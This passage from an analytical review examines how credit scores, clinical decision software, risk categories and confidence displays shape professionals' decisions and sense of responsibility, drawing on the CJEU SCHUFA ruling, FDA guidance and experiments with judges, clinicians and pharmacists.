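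If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ could not have obtained that information from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed it to her and the lender did not have it. The Wiesbaden court pointed out this gap in protection, and the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) describes it as one of the CJEU's arguments for treating the score as a decision.

The CJEU also relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders used the scores, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that producing a score is automated decision-making if another party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. National Law Review reports that the CJEU therefore rejected SCHUFA's view that only its customers made decisions. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, any human involvement at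 the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores for almost all credit decisions.

The same score can therefore be a decision in one place and advice in another. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another looks into their income and refuses 60. The score would probably count as a decision at the first bank but might remain advice at the second. Printing "for information only" on every report would not change this. The test sets no threshold percentage, so a bank that refuses 85 could not be sure how a court would rule.

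A bank's refusal rate, like other measures of reliance, does not measure whether its loan officers regard the refusals as their own judgment. But the CJEU's test protects applicants, and an applicant with almost no chance of a loan needs to know how SCHUFA calculated the score, whatever the loan officers think of their role.

The judgment still allows credit scoring, but only under certain conditions, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). German law already required scores to use relevant data and a scientifically recognised statistical method. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this law was compatible with Article 22, because it regulated only the use of scores. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

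### Whether a clinician can check the advice

The FDA's test for medical software concerns what the software is designed to make possible, rather than how often people follow it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which exempts it from the FDA's requirements for devices. In its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

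- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

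The FDA suggests that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the information the software uses and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. It also suggests that the software point out anything relevant about the individual patient, including missing data. At a public meeting in March 2026, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official confirmed that software based on a large language model can qualify if it allows this kind of review.

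Explanations are of little use when professionals have no time to read them. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. The emergency physician's blood-clot program would therefore probably fail, even if it explained its estimate well.

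Software can meet the criterion even if clinicians rarely check its reasoning, because the criterion concerns whether the developer intends them to be able to check it. The FDA may ask developers for evidence from usability tests, but the official said it had no specific recommendations on which tests would be enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations lead people to check advice.

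The European and American tests could therefore give opposite results. If physicians accept a well-explained list of treatments in almost every case, the software might still meet the FDA's criteria. Under the CJEU's reasoning, that much reliance would suggest that the software was effectively making the decisions, although the SCHUFA judgment was about credit.

### Single recommendations and risk scores after the 2026 revision

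The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, partly to change how it treats software that gives only one answer. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), explains that the 2022 version had required software to give more than one recommendation. Another law firm, Frier Levitt, reports criticism that this encouraged developers to build artificial choices into their tools.

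The revision is narrower than it may appear, because the FDA still says that software fails the third criterion if it provides a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. Cooley calls such software "non-device", which is looser than the FDA's wording, because the FDA has not said that the software meets the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

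At the March meeting, the official said the FDA would also exercise enforcement discretion for software that shows a single risk score, if one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The table gives examples from the guidance and the meeting.

| Output | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Ranked list of arthritis treatments | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
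| One specific antibiotic to consider | Enforcement discretion, if it is the only appropriate option |
| Risk of a future cardiovascular event | Enforcement discretion, if a single score is appropriate |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulated device, because the clinician has too little time to review the basis |
| Alarm for a stroke or sepsis | Regulated device, because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision |

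The 24-hour limit is flexible. The official said some software that predicts harm within 24 hours could still meet the fourth criterion, presumably if the clinician has enough time to consider the advice.

In this scheme, a risk percentage and an instruction to give a particular drug both count as single outputs, while a ranked list of treatments meets the third criterion. The Kentucky evidence suggests instead separating outputs that name an action from those that only give a risk level, because naming an action changed judges' decisions even when they already had the risk level. Offering several options also doesn't clearly protect clinical judgment, since physicians in the sepsis experiment did not choose significantly worse treatments with a single recommendation than with several options.

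The guidance is not binding, and it mainly tells manufacturers which software the FDA intends to regulate. It does not determine whether a physician or a manufacturer would be liable for a mistake.

### How observers judge a reviewer who uses AI

Members of the public may also look beyond an output's label when they judge who made a decision. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults without legal expertise to read about a fictional legal case in which a human reviewer had used an AI system. The outcome was inappropriate because the process had given too little weight to mitigating information.

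Each participant read one of three versions and rated statements about the reviewer and the AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The ownership statements were about whether the decision belonged to the reviewer and reflected the reviewer's own judgment.

| AI's role | Reviewer's role | Reviewer's ownership | Reviewer's control | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.66 | 5.07 | 5.56 | 1.99 |
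| Moderate: wrote a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.70 | 3.94 | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Large: did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming | 3.88 | 3.32 | 3.87 | 4.76 |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. But the versions also changed what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene, so the differences do not show the effect of calling an output a recommendation or a decision. Liu and Li acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. The reviewer handled an AI recommendation in both the moderate and large versions, so the fall in ownership between them, from 4.70 to 3.88, probably had little to do with the word "recommendation".

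The ownership ratings also partly measure how well participants understood the story. Someone who has just read that the reviewer only checked for procedural errors can infer that the decision did not reflect the reviewer's own judgment. The control ratings have the same problem, and it weakens Liu and Li's exploratory analysis of whether ownership and control explain the differences in responsibility.

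The responsibility score combined legal responsibility, blame and the duty to prevent errors, so it does not measure legal liability. All participants were aged 18 to 35. Liu and Li could not establish why 18 of the 318 people they initially recorded were missing from the analysis, though so few exclusions are unlikely to explain such large differences.

### More responsibility with an AI partner than with a colleague

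*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its four experiments, 1,801 people from an online panel imagined a two-member bank team that, depending on the version, had discriminated against loan applicants, lent people more than they could repay, or misnumbered application files. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a human colleague.

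On a 100-point scale, participants assigned the human member about 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI system. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four experiments.

The results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Liu and Li compared a large AI role with a small one, while these experiments compared an AI partner with a human one. People may hold a reviewer less responsible as an AI system takes over more of the work, but still hold that reviewer more responsible than if a colleague had done the same work. Participants who took more responsibility with an AI partner also did not always take most of it. In one experiment, they gave themselves an average of 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a colleague, assigning more than half of the responsibility to the partner in both cases.

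The researchers attribute this effect to people seeing AI as less free to act than a human colleague. In the experiment that tested this explanation, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may partly have been justifying their earlier answer.

### Observers' judgments and professionals' own

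One of the bank experiments asked some participants to imagine being on the team themselves and others to read about an employee called Jo. Those who imagined themselves on the team rated their own responsibility at 56 points with an AI partner and 45 with a human colleague, while the others rated Jo's at 64 and 55. Having an AI partner raised the ratings by a similar amount in both groups, but participants held themselves less responsible than others held Jo.

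Even the participants who rated themselves were only imagining the job. They had not assessed any loans and would not have to answer for a real mistake. The experiment therefore shows how people expect to assign responsibility, not how a loan officer feels after refusing an applicant.

Liu and Li's ownership ratings are further removed from a professional's own view, because they describe someone else's decision. A reviewer who spends an afternoon checking the file before agreeing with an AI recommendation may feel that the decision is fully hers, while an observer who knows only that the AI wrote the recommendation may credit the AI. Another reviewer may sign whatever the system produces because her manager expects it, and the public may blame her for the result even if she never felt she had a choice.

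### Changing only the word

None of these experiments changed only the word. The emergency hotline experiment came closer, but its flags and recommendations gave participants different information. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* suggests studying whether it matters if an organisation presents AI as an "advisor" or a "co-decider".

In a direct test, researchers could give two groups of professionals the same cases and the same AI output, such as "refuse the loan", under the heading "recommendation" for one group and "decision" for the other. Both groups would have the same power to change the output, take the same steps to do so and face the same consequences for a mistake. The researchers could then ask the professionals whose judgment the result reflected and how responsible they felt, and record how often each group overrode the output.

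Such a test would be hard to match to ordinary work, where the label usually reflects a real difference in procedure. An output called a decision often takes effect unless someone intervenes, whereas a recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it. If professionals felt less ownership when the output was called a "decision", the researchers would need to check whether those professionals had understood that they had the same power to change it under either label.

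## A percentage or a risk category

A program that estimates how likely a patient or defendant is to become violent can show the result as a percentage, such as 20%, or as a category, such as "moderate risk". Whoever defined the categories has already decided what counts as moderate, while a percentage leaves the professional to decide whether the risk is large or small.

Much of the evidence concerns violence-risk reports, which hospitals and courts use to judge how likely a person is to harm someone. Most of the experiments predate modern AI, but newer risk tools use the same formats.

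### Twenty percent or 20 in 100

Even two ways of writing the same number can lead to different decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess people's mental health for courts, to read summaries of hospital patients and judge how likely each was to harm someone within six months of discharge. They also tested how clinicians responded to different ways of stating a risk. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues later summarised the result in *Communicating violence risk*, reporting that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read "20 out of 100 patients" than "20% likely".

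Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the images that frequencies bring to mind. "20 out of 100" suggests 20 people committing assaults, while "20%" describes one patient's risk in the abstract. A clinician who keeps the patient in hospital would probably say she judged the risk to be too high, and would not suspect that she might have discharged him if the report had said "20%".

The format had a different effect when clinicians made their own estimates. Those who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in probabilities, but they considered a patient more dangerous at any given estimate. A clinician who writes "10 in 100" may therefore be as worried as a colleague who writes "20%".

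The data come from three postal surveys of members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998* (Slovic and Monahan, 2013) reports response rates of 28%, 42.6% and 46.6%, so the clinicians who replied may not be typical. It describes questions about risk, monitoring and rehospitalisation, but none about how responsible the clinicians felt.

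### How clinicians understand a probability

An earlier experiment suggests that many clinicians have no stable sense of what a given probability of violence means. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, gave 137 forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists, eight descriptions of fictional patients. The clinicians estimated the chance that each patient would harm someone else within three years. They then said whether they would call the patient dangerous, and whether they would use coercion if the patient refused hospital treatment.

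About half of the clinicians marked their estimates on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The others used a scale that had many small values, such as 1%, 2% and 5%, and ended at "greater than 40%".

| Clinicians' answers | Scale from 0 to 100% | Scale with many small values |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Called the patient dangerous | 33% | 33% |
| Would use coercion | 35% | 35% |
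| Called the patient dangerous, when they estimated a 20% chance of harm | 2% | 53% |

Changing the scale halved the clinicians' average estimate but barely changed their decisions. For one patient, the average estimate was 52% on one scale and 27% on the other. The clinicians put the patients in nearly the same order on both scales, so they seem to have used the numbers mainly for ranking.

Slovic and Monahan were surprised that the label "dangerous" was more stable than the probabilities. They still advised against returning to simple labels, because a decision about a borderline patient should depend on whether the risk is 27% or 52%. They recommended basing the probabilities on statistical studies of real patients.

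A statistical tool would solve only part of the problem. It can calculate the same 20% every time, but one clinician may find that figure reassuring and another alarming. This is an inference, because the experiment tested how clinicians produce estimates rather than how they use a program's advice.

People also disagree about which probabilities a label covers. In a companion experiment with young adults, mostly students, most participants each switched from "not dangerous" to "dangerous" at a fairly consistent probability, but that probability ranged from 30% to 90% across participants. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* describes wide differences in how professionals interpret labels such as "high risk". Two tools that measure similar risks may also place the same person in different categories.

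### Where the line falls and what risk is tolerable

Suppose a court's software labels defendants "high risk" if they have at least a 20% chance of arrest for a violent crime within a year, and "low risk" otherwise. A defendant at 19% is "low risk" and one at 21% is "high risk", though their risks are almost the same. A defendant at 60% is also "high risk", despite being nearly three times as likely to be arrested as the one at 21%.

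A judge who sees only the risk category may assume that everyone in it has the average risk. If three-quarters of the high-risk defendants are at 21% and a quarter are at 60%, the average is about 31%. A judge willing to release people up to a 50% risk would release them all, including those at 60%. A stricter judge with a limit of 25% would detain them all, including those at 21%. If they saw the percentages, both judges would release the defendants at 21% and detain those at 60%.

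Under McLaughlin and Spiess's formula for decisions without a recommendation, a judge who considers a mistaken release four times as bad as a needless detention should detain anyone whose risk is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The table applies the formula to judges who weigh the two errors differently.

| How much worse a mistaken release is | Detain from | Defendant at 19% ("low") | Defendant at 21% ("high") | Defendant at 60% ("high") |
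|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Release | Release | Detain |
| Four times as bad | 20% | Release | Detain | Detain |
| Nine times as bad | 10% | Detain | Detain | Detain |

The labels match the decisions of only the judge in the middle row. If the other two judges detain everyone labelled "high" and release everyone labelled "low", they are applying a tolerance for risk that is not their own, probably without knowing it.

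Developers sometimes choose a cut-off by weighing errors in this way. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk tools in criminal justice, gives the example of a developer who starts "high risk" at 50% because of the relative harm of each kind of misclassification. But a cut-off can also have little to do with how much risk is tolerable. The paper also notes that a tool for allocating probation supervision would be useless if it labelled 90% of people "high risk", so a developer might raise the cut-off just to make the groups a practical size. A judge who reads "high" as "too high to release" would then misunderstand the purpose of the cut-off.

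Pennsylvania's sentencing tool shows how easily the cut-offs between risk categories can change. It adds up points to give a score from 0 to 18, then sorts people into low, typical and high risk. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an audit recommended changes that included dropping the high-risk category, because it was inaccurate, and raising its cut-off. Either change could give the same person a different label. In the final version of the tool, judges don't see the label. They see "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk people and "NA" for everyone else, so the cut-offs also determine whether a judge learns that there is more information to look up.

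Some American courts make the judgment about tolerable risk more openly. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use in decisions about pretrial release, scores the risks of missing court and of new crime from 1 to 6 and flags a risk of violence. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction turns them into a recommendation with its own formula, reflecting "local circumstances and values". The formula takes into account the jurisdiction's tolerance for misbehaviour, among other things (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). Two counties could therefore recommend different conditions for the same defendant. Judges receive both the scores and the recommendation, so they can at least see that the county has added something to the prediction.

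When the advice is a percentage, the professional still has to judge how much risk is tolerable. A judge who sees 21% has to decide whether that is too much, and her answer can reflect her own view of the two errors. On Zeiser's account, that gives her a stronger claim to own the decision than if she had followed the label.

### What a percentage may leave out

The judge can weigh 21% sensibly only if she knows what period it covers. A 21% chance of violence in the next month calls for a different response from a 21% chance over ten years. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* gives a medical example: a 7% risk of breast cancer is high over five years but low over a lifetime. If the program does not state the period, the professional has to guess, and two colleagues may guess differently.

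Readers also need to know which group a percentage describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, criticises the statement "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it does not specify who is at risk. The guide's preferred wording is "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes", which gives both the group and the period.

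A professional also needs the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs among comparable people. A defendant's 21% risk of rearrest is below average if 40% of similar defendants are arrested again, but about four times the average if only 5% are. Without the base rate, the judge cannot tell whether the defendant's risk is unusual, though the base rate doesn't determine how much risk is tolerable.

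Risk categories can also mislead, especially when the outcome is rare. *Forks Over Knives* mentions a group in which 4.9% of people failed to appear in court. Someone with twice the average risk would still have about a 90% chance of appearing, but a tool that ranked people against each other might label that person "high risk".

Some outputs that look like measurements are categories. California's parole tool predicts the likelihood of arrest for a felony within three years of release. But under the regulation quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), each person gets a "risk number value" from 1 to 5, in which 3 means a high risk of drug offences, 4 of property offences and 5 of violent offences. A parole officer would be wrong to read 4 as twice the risk of 2. The Public Safety Assessment's scores from 1 to 6 are not percentages either.

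Experiments with lay people suggest that adding a number improves understanding more than it changes decisions. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, 155 former jurors considered a hypothetical defendant and predicted the most violence when they received no estimate of how often such people reoffend. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of the same study, reports that the label "medium risk" alone led to severe overestimates, though sentencing and release decisions did not differ between formats. Numbers may not fully correct this, since the 199 lay participants in the larger of two experiments in *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* overestimated the risk in every format.

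### The case for categories

Categories take less time to use. A Kentucky judge who has a few minutes on the phone can act on "low", "moderate" or "high" without working out what a percentage implies. If the people who set the cut-offs had good data and thought carefully about both kinds of error, their cut-offs may also be better than those a tired judge would choose during the call.

Consistency is probably the strongest argument for a risk category. Judges may read the same probability differently. *Forks Over Knives* cites a study in which federal judges in New York attached different probabilities to legal standards such as "beyond a reasonable doubt". A shared category could make judges treat similar defendants more alike, which matters because it's hard to justify to a defendant that release depends on which judge handles the case.

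Risk categories can make judges' decisions more consistent, but partly by replacing each judge's tolerance for risk with the one built into the cut-off. Whether that is an improvement depends on who should decide how much risk the public accepts. A legislature or court has some authority to decide this, while a software company choosing a convenient cut-off has much less. Labels also won't produce consistency if judges have different ideas of what "high" means, so judges need a shared definition as well as a shared label.

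Judges may find categories more useful. A study of involuntary hospitalisation, also titled *Communicating violence risk*, randomly assigned each of 403 judges one of ten fictional reports. Among the reports that predicted violence, the judges rated categories as better evidence than probabilities or frequencies, but none of the three formats led to stricter rulings than the others. Only about 18% of the judges contacted took part. The result also differs from the clinicians' stronger reaction to frequencies, which could be because the studies involved different professions or different decisions.

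In a newer interview study, *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, clinicians tried a tool that estimates suicide risk after self-harm on two written cases. Eleven of them (73%) preferred percentages to categories, which some criticised as misleading and outdated. They also wanted clearer guidance on how to interpret the percentages, but acknowledged that it is hard to define the point at which a risk becomes concerning.

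More than half of the clinicians thought the tool's estimate for the higher-risk case was too low. A percentage makes this kind of disagreement easier to notice. A clinician who expects 30% and sees 10% knows that the tool's estimate is lower than hers, but if she saw only a category, and 10% and 30% both counted as "high risk", she might think the tool had confirmed her view.

Developers can show both a percentage and a risk category. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, which tested an updated tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients, favours individual probabilities but accepts that low, medium and high bands may have practical advantages. A screen could show "21% within one year; high risk, which starts at 20%", along with the average risk for similar people and the name of the body that set the cut-off. The professional could then use the category when time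 is short and still see that a defendant is only just above the cut-off. This display would not show how uncertain the estimate is.

### Who decided that the risk was too high

These studies measured perceived risk, decisions about hypothetical people, and which formats professionals preferred. None reports measuring felt responsibility or decision ownership. A percentage gives a professional more to decide, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the decision feel more like her own.

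A judge may not welcome the extra responsibility that comes with seeing a percentage. A "low risk" label, like Kentucky's recommendations, may protect her from blame if a defendant she releases commits a crime. If she saw only "19%", she would have to explain why she accepted a chance of almost one in five. The percentage could make her feel more responsible and more inclined to detain the defendant, so greater ownership would not necessarily mean a better decision.

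A risk category can leave it unclear who judged the risk to be intolerable. *Risky Business*, an article on the consequences of predicting violence, argues that mental health professionals have limited influence on whether someone is locked up because the court or parole board makes the final decision. A psychiatrist may therefore write "high risk" believing that the judge will decide whether the risk justifies detention. The judge may take "high risk" to mean that the psychiatrist thinks detention is justified, and order it even though neither of them has considered how much risk would justify it.

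## Confidence scores beside the advice

A percentage on a physician's screen may be the patient's risk, such as a 20% risk of a blood clot, or a confidence score, which describes how reliable the program's estimate is. The risk percentages shown to judges and psychiatrists are of the first kind. Suppose the program estimates a 20% risk for two patients. For the first, it has data on thousands of similar people, and the plausible range is 18% to 22%. For the second, a blood test is missing and the program has little data on similar people, so the range is 5% to 50%. The physician has more reason to rely on the first estimate.

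The two kinds of number overlap when the program answers yes or no, because "no clot, 80% confident" implies a 20% chance of a clot. But if the screen shows "high risk of a clot, confidence 55%", the 55% could be either the chance that the patient has a clot or the chance that "high risk" is the right category.

### What a calibrated score can tell a professional

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 answers marked 80% confident, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are right, the system is overconfident, and a physician who trusts the score will follow too many wrong answers. A physician cannot tell from one case whether a score is calibrated, because even a well-calibrated system gets about one in five of the answers it marks 80% wrong.

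A calibrated score may still be of little help. A system that is right 80% of the time could mark every answer 80% confident and be perfectly calibrated, but the physician would not know which answers to check. Another equally accurate and calibrated system might mark half of its answers 98% and the other half 62%. Of 100 answers, it would get 49 right in the first group and 31 in the second. The physician could concentrate on the second group, which contains 19 of the 20 errors.

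Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. A score that was accurate in one hospital may be too high in another where the patients are older or the scanner is different.

### Pharmacists checking pills

Before a pharmacy hands over a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the bottle contains the right pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 licensed US pharmacists do this online. They compared a photograph of each bottle's contents with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without, in random order.

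The researchers randomly assigned 15 pharmacists to a "black-box" version of the AI, which showed whether the pills matched the reference in imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). Four green ticks meant "accept", and any mismatch meant "reject". The other 15 pharmacists saw the same ticks and a histogram of the AI's certainty. The model produced the histogram by analysing each photograph 50 times with different parts of its network randomly switched off. The histogram showed a single green peak if the model was confident each time, and bars spread out in several colours if the results varied.

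The model normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. Lester and colleagues selected images that lowered this to 79%, so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. A confidence display calibrated for ordinary prescriptions would therefore have overstated the model's accuracy in the experiment. The model recommended the right action for 82 of the 100 bottles, because it correctly advised rejecting three whose pills it had misidentified.

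The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision. The figures without AI depend only on whether the bottle was correctly filled.

| Bottle and AI advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | Black-box AI | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly filled, AI advised accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correctly filled, AI advised rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
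| Misfilled, AI advised rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled, AI advised accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Both versions of the AI led to some over-reliance. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a bottle, pharmacists rejected it 19% of the time with the black-box version and 14% of the time with the histogram. Without AI, they rejected about 5% of correctly filled bottles.

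However, pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected about 53 of the 900 correctly filled bottles that the AI advised accepting, compared with about seven in the black-box group. Pharmacists working without AI rejected good bottles at roughly the same rate as the histogram group, so the histogram seems to have cancelled the benefit of correct advice to accept.

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty helped pharmacists reject misfilled bottles that they had been advised to accept. The evidence for this is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the rates of 83.3% and 76.7% correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

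Another report on the same trial, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), weakens the conclusion further. According to this report, the histogram showed high certainty when the AI approved the wrong pills, so it gave no warning about those two bottles. It also showed a solid green bar whenever the AI correctly advised accepting a bottle, so uncertainty about a particular bottle cannot explain the 53 needless rejections. Seeing scattered bars on other bottles may have made the pharmacists more cautious in general, or the 15 people in that group may have been more cautious to begin with.

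Even so, the histogram may have done more good than harm. Pharmacists who saw it accepted about 18 of their 360 misfilled bottles, compared with about 34 in the black-box group, and most of that difference came from bottles that the AI had correctly advised rejecting. They also rejected about 86 of 1,140 correctly filled bottles, compared with 52. Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram because giving a patient the wrong drug is much worse than checking a bottle twice. But 24% of the bottles in the experiment were misfilled, far more than in an ordinary pharmacy, where needless rejections would make up a larger share of the extra checks.

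The pharmacists who saw the histogram were also faster than the black-box group. They averaged 5.4 seconds compared with 6.3 when the AI correctly advised rejecting a bottle, and 7.6 seconds compared with 9.3 when it wrongly advised rejecting one. They were faster than pharmacists without AI except when the AI wrongly advised rejection, while the black-box version never saved time. It would be surprising if an extra chart made the task quicker, and the histogram group was about seven years younger on average, which could account for some of the gap. The trials without AI also used different bottles.

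Kim, Rowell and colleagues' follow-up with 50 pharmacists, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2026), does not resolve these doubts because it varied when the advice appeared rather than whether it showed uncertainty.

### Physicians with a traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice

In the pharmacist trial, the model that gave the advice also supplied the measure of uncertainty. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) obtained a rating from several models in a newer trial, described in their June preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious clinical errors into three of the six recommendations.

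Training alone does not seem to stop such errors from misleading physicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises an earlier trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who received error-free ones.

In the newer trial, the control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating of each recommendation and a coloured light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or very small. The trial's registration listed a target of 50 participants, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

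The registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, explains how the researchers planned to make the rating. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each state how confident they were in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
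- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests was 85%. Ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% would average 70% and produce a red light, while ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% would average 90% and produce an orange one. The researchers used an average so that one badly calibrated model would have less influence, but this does not help if all three models are overconfident. Only two of the models were independent of the adviser, since GPT-5.1 was rating a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The colours also depend on comparing the models' stated confidence in one recommendation with ChatGPT's past accuracy on many questions, which is meaningful only if the stated confidence is calibrated.

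The planted errors may have made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. A model may easily detect an error that a person has inserted into an otherwise sound recommendation. Its own errors could be much harder for it to detect, because whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis may also lead it to judge that diagnosis correct. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's own mistakes would test this.

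### Why the trial cannot separate the parts of the bundle

The study had only two groups, and one received the benchmark accuracy, the numerical rating and the colour together. Any one of these could have produced the benefit, or they may have worked only in combination.

The benchmark accuracy and the rating would probably work in different ways. The benchmark accuracy was the same for every case, like the scores from the system that marks all its answers 80% confident. It could make physicians more sceptical of ChatGPT in general but, unlike the rating, could not show them which three recommendations were wrong. The colour added no information to the two numbers, but it may have caught physicians' attention or saved them from comparing the numbers.

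A larger trial could give some physicians only the benchmark accuracy, others only the rating and others the rating with the light. It could also include a group whose lights were unrelated to the quality of the advice. If that group also scored higher than the controls, the light would seem to work mainly by making people stop and think. If its members did worse when a wrong recommendation had a green light, they would probably be relying on the light.

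### A second thing to defer to

The best argument for confidence scores is that nobody can check everything equally carefully. Suppose a physician receives 1,000 answers, 900 marked 98% confident and 100 marked 60%. If the scores are calibrated, about 18 answers in the first group and 40 in the second are wrong. By checking only the 100 least certain answers, she could find up to 40 of the 58 errors, whereas 100 answers chosen at random would contain about six. She would use the scores to decide which answers to check, and would still make the diagnosis herself.

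Some evidence fits this account. One pharmacist in the trial told Kim and colleagues that red and yellow bars made them slow down, and that "just knowing there's uncertainty, is enough". In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, people trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer over the diagnosis when it displayed low confidence. They may have been doing more of the work themselves, though the extra time does not show that they used it well.

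The physician can also use the same score to decide which answers to accept without checking. In the example, 18 wrong answers marked 98% reach patients, and she is responsible for all of them though she examined none. Another pharmacist said that when the histogram was entirely green, "it was easier to make my decision". Relying on a green display is sensible if green answers are nearly always right, but the AI displayed high certainty for both of the misfilled bottles it approved.

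The traffic light makes the problem clearer because it is itself algorithmic advice. A physician who rejects ChatGPT's diagnosis after seeing a red light may be following three other systems instead. Her score could rise whether the light led her to recheck the patient's test results and find the error, or she chose a different diagnosis simply because the light was red. In the first case the light helped her use her own judgment, but in the second she deferred to the light instead of ChatGPT.

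Webcam recordings of the pharmacists' eye movements suggest that they can rely on the histogram and still check the pills for themselves. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that pharmacists looked last at the histogram in 51% of the trials that included it. They looked last at the photograph of the pills in only 24% of those trials, compared with 48% in the black-box group and 66% without AI. The histogram may therefore have often settled the decision. Yet pharmacists with the histogram also looked at the pills for slightly longer, with a median of 0.92 seconds compared with 0.80 in both other conditions.

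Confidence scores may also affect people's confidence in their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence, and the effect could continue after the AI was gone. This made most users' self-confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. A physician affected this way might sincerely say she was 90% sure of her diagnosis without realising that the number on the screen had made her so sure. Asking for her confidence before showing her the system's would make the change visible.

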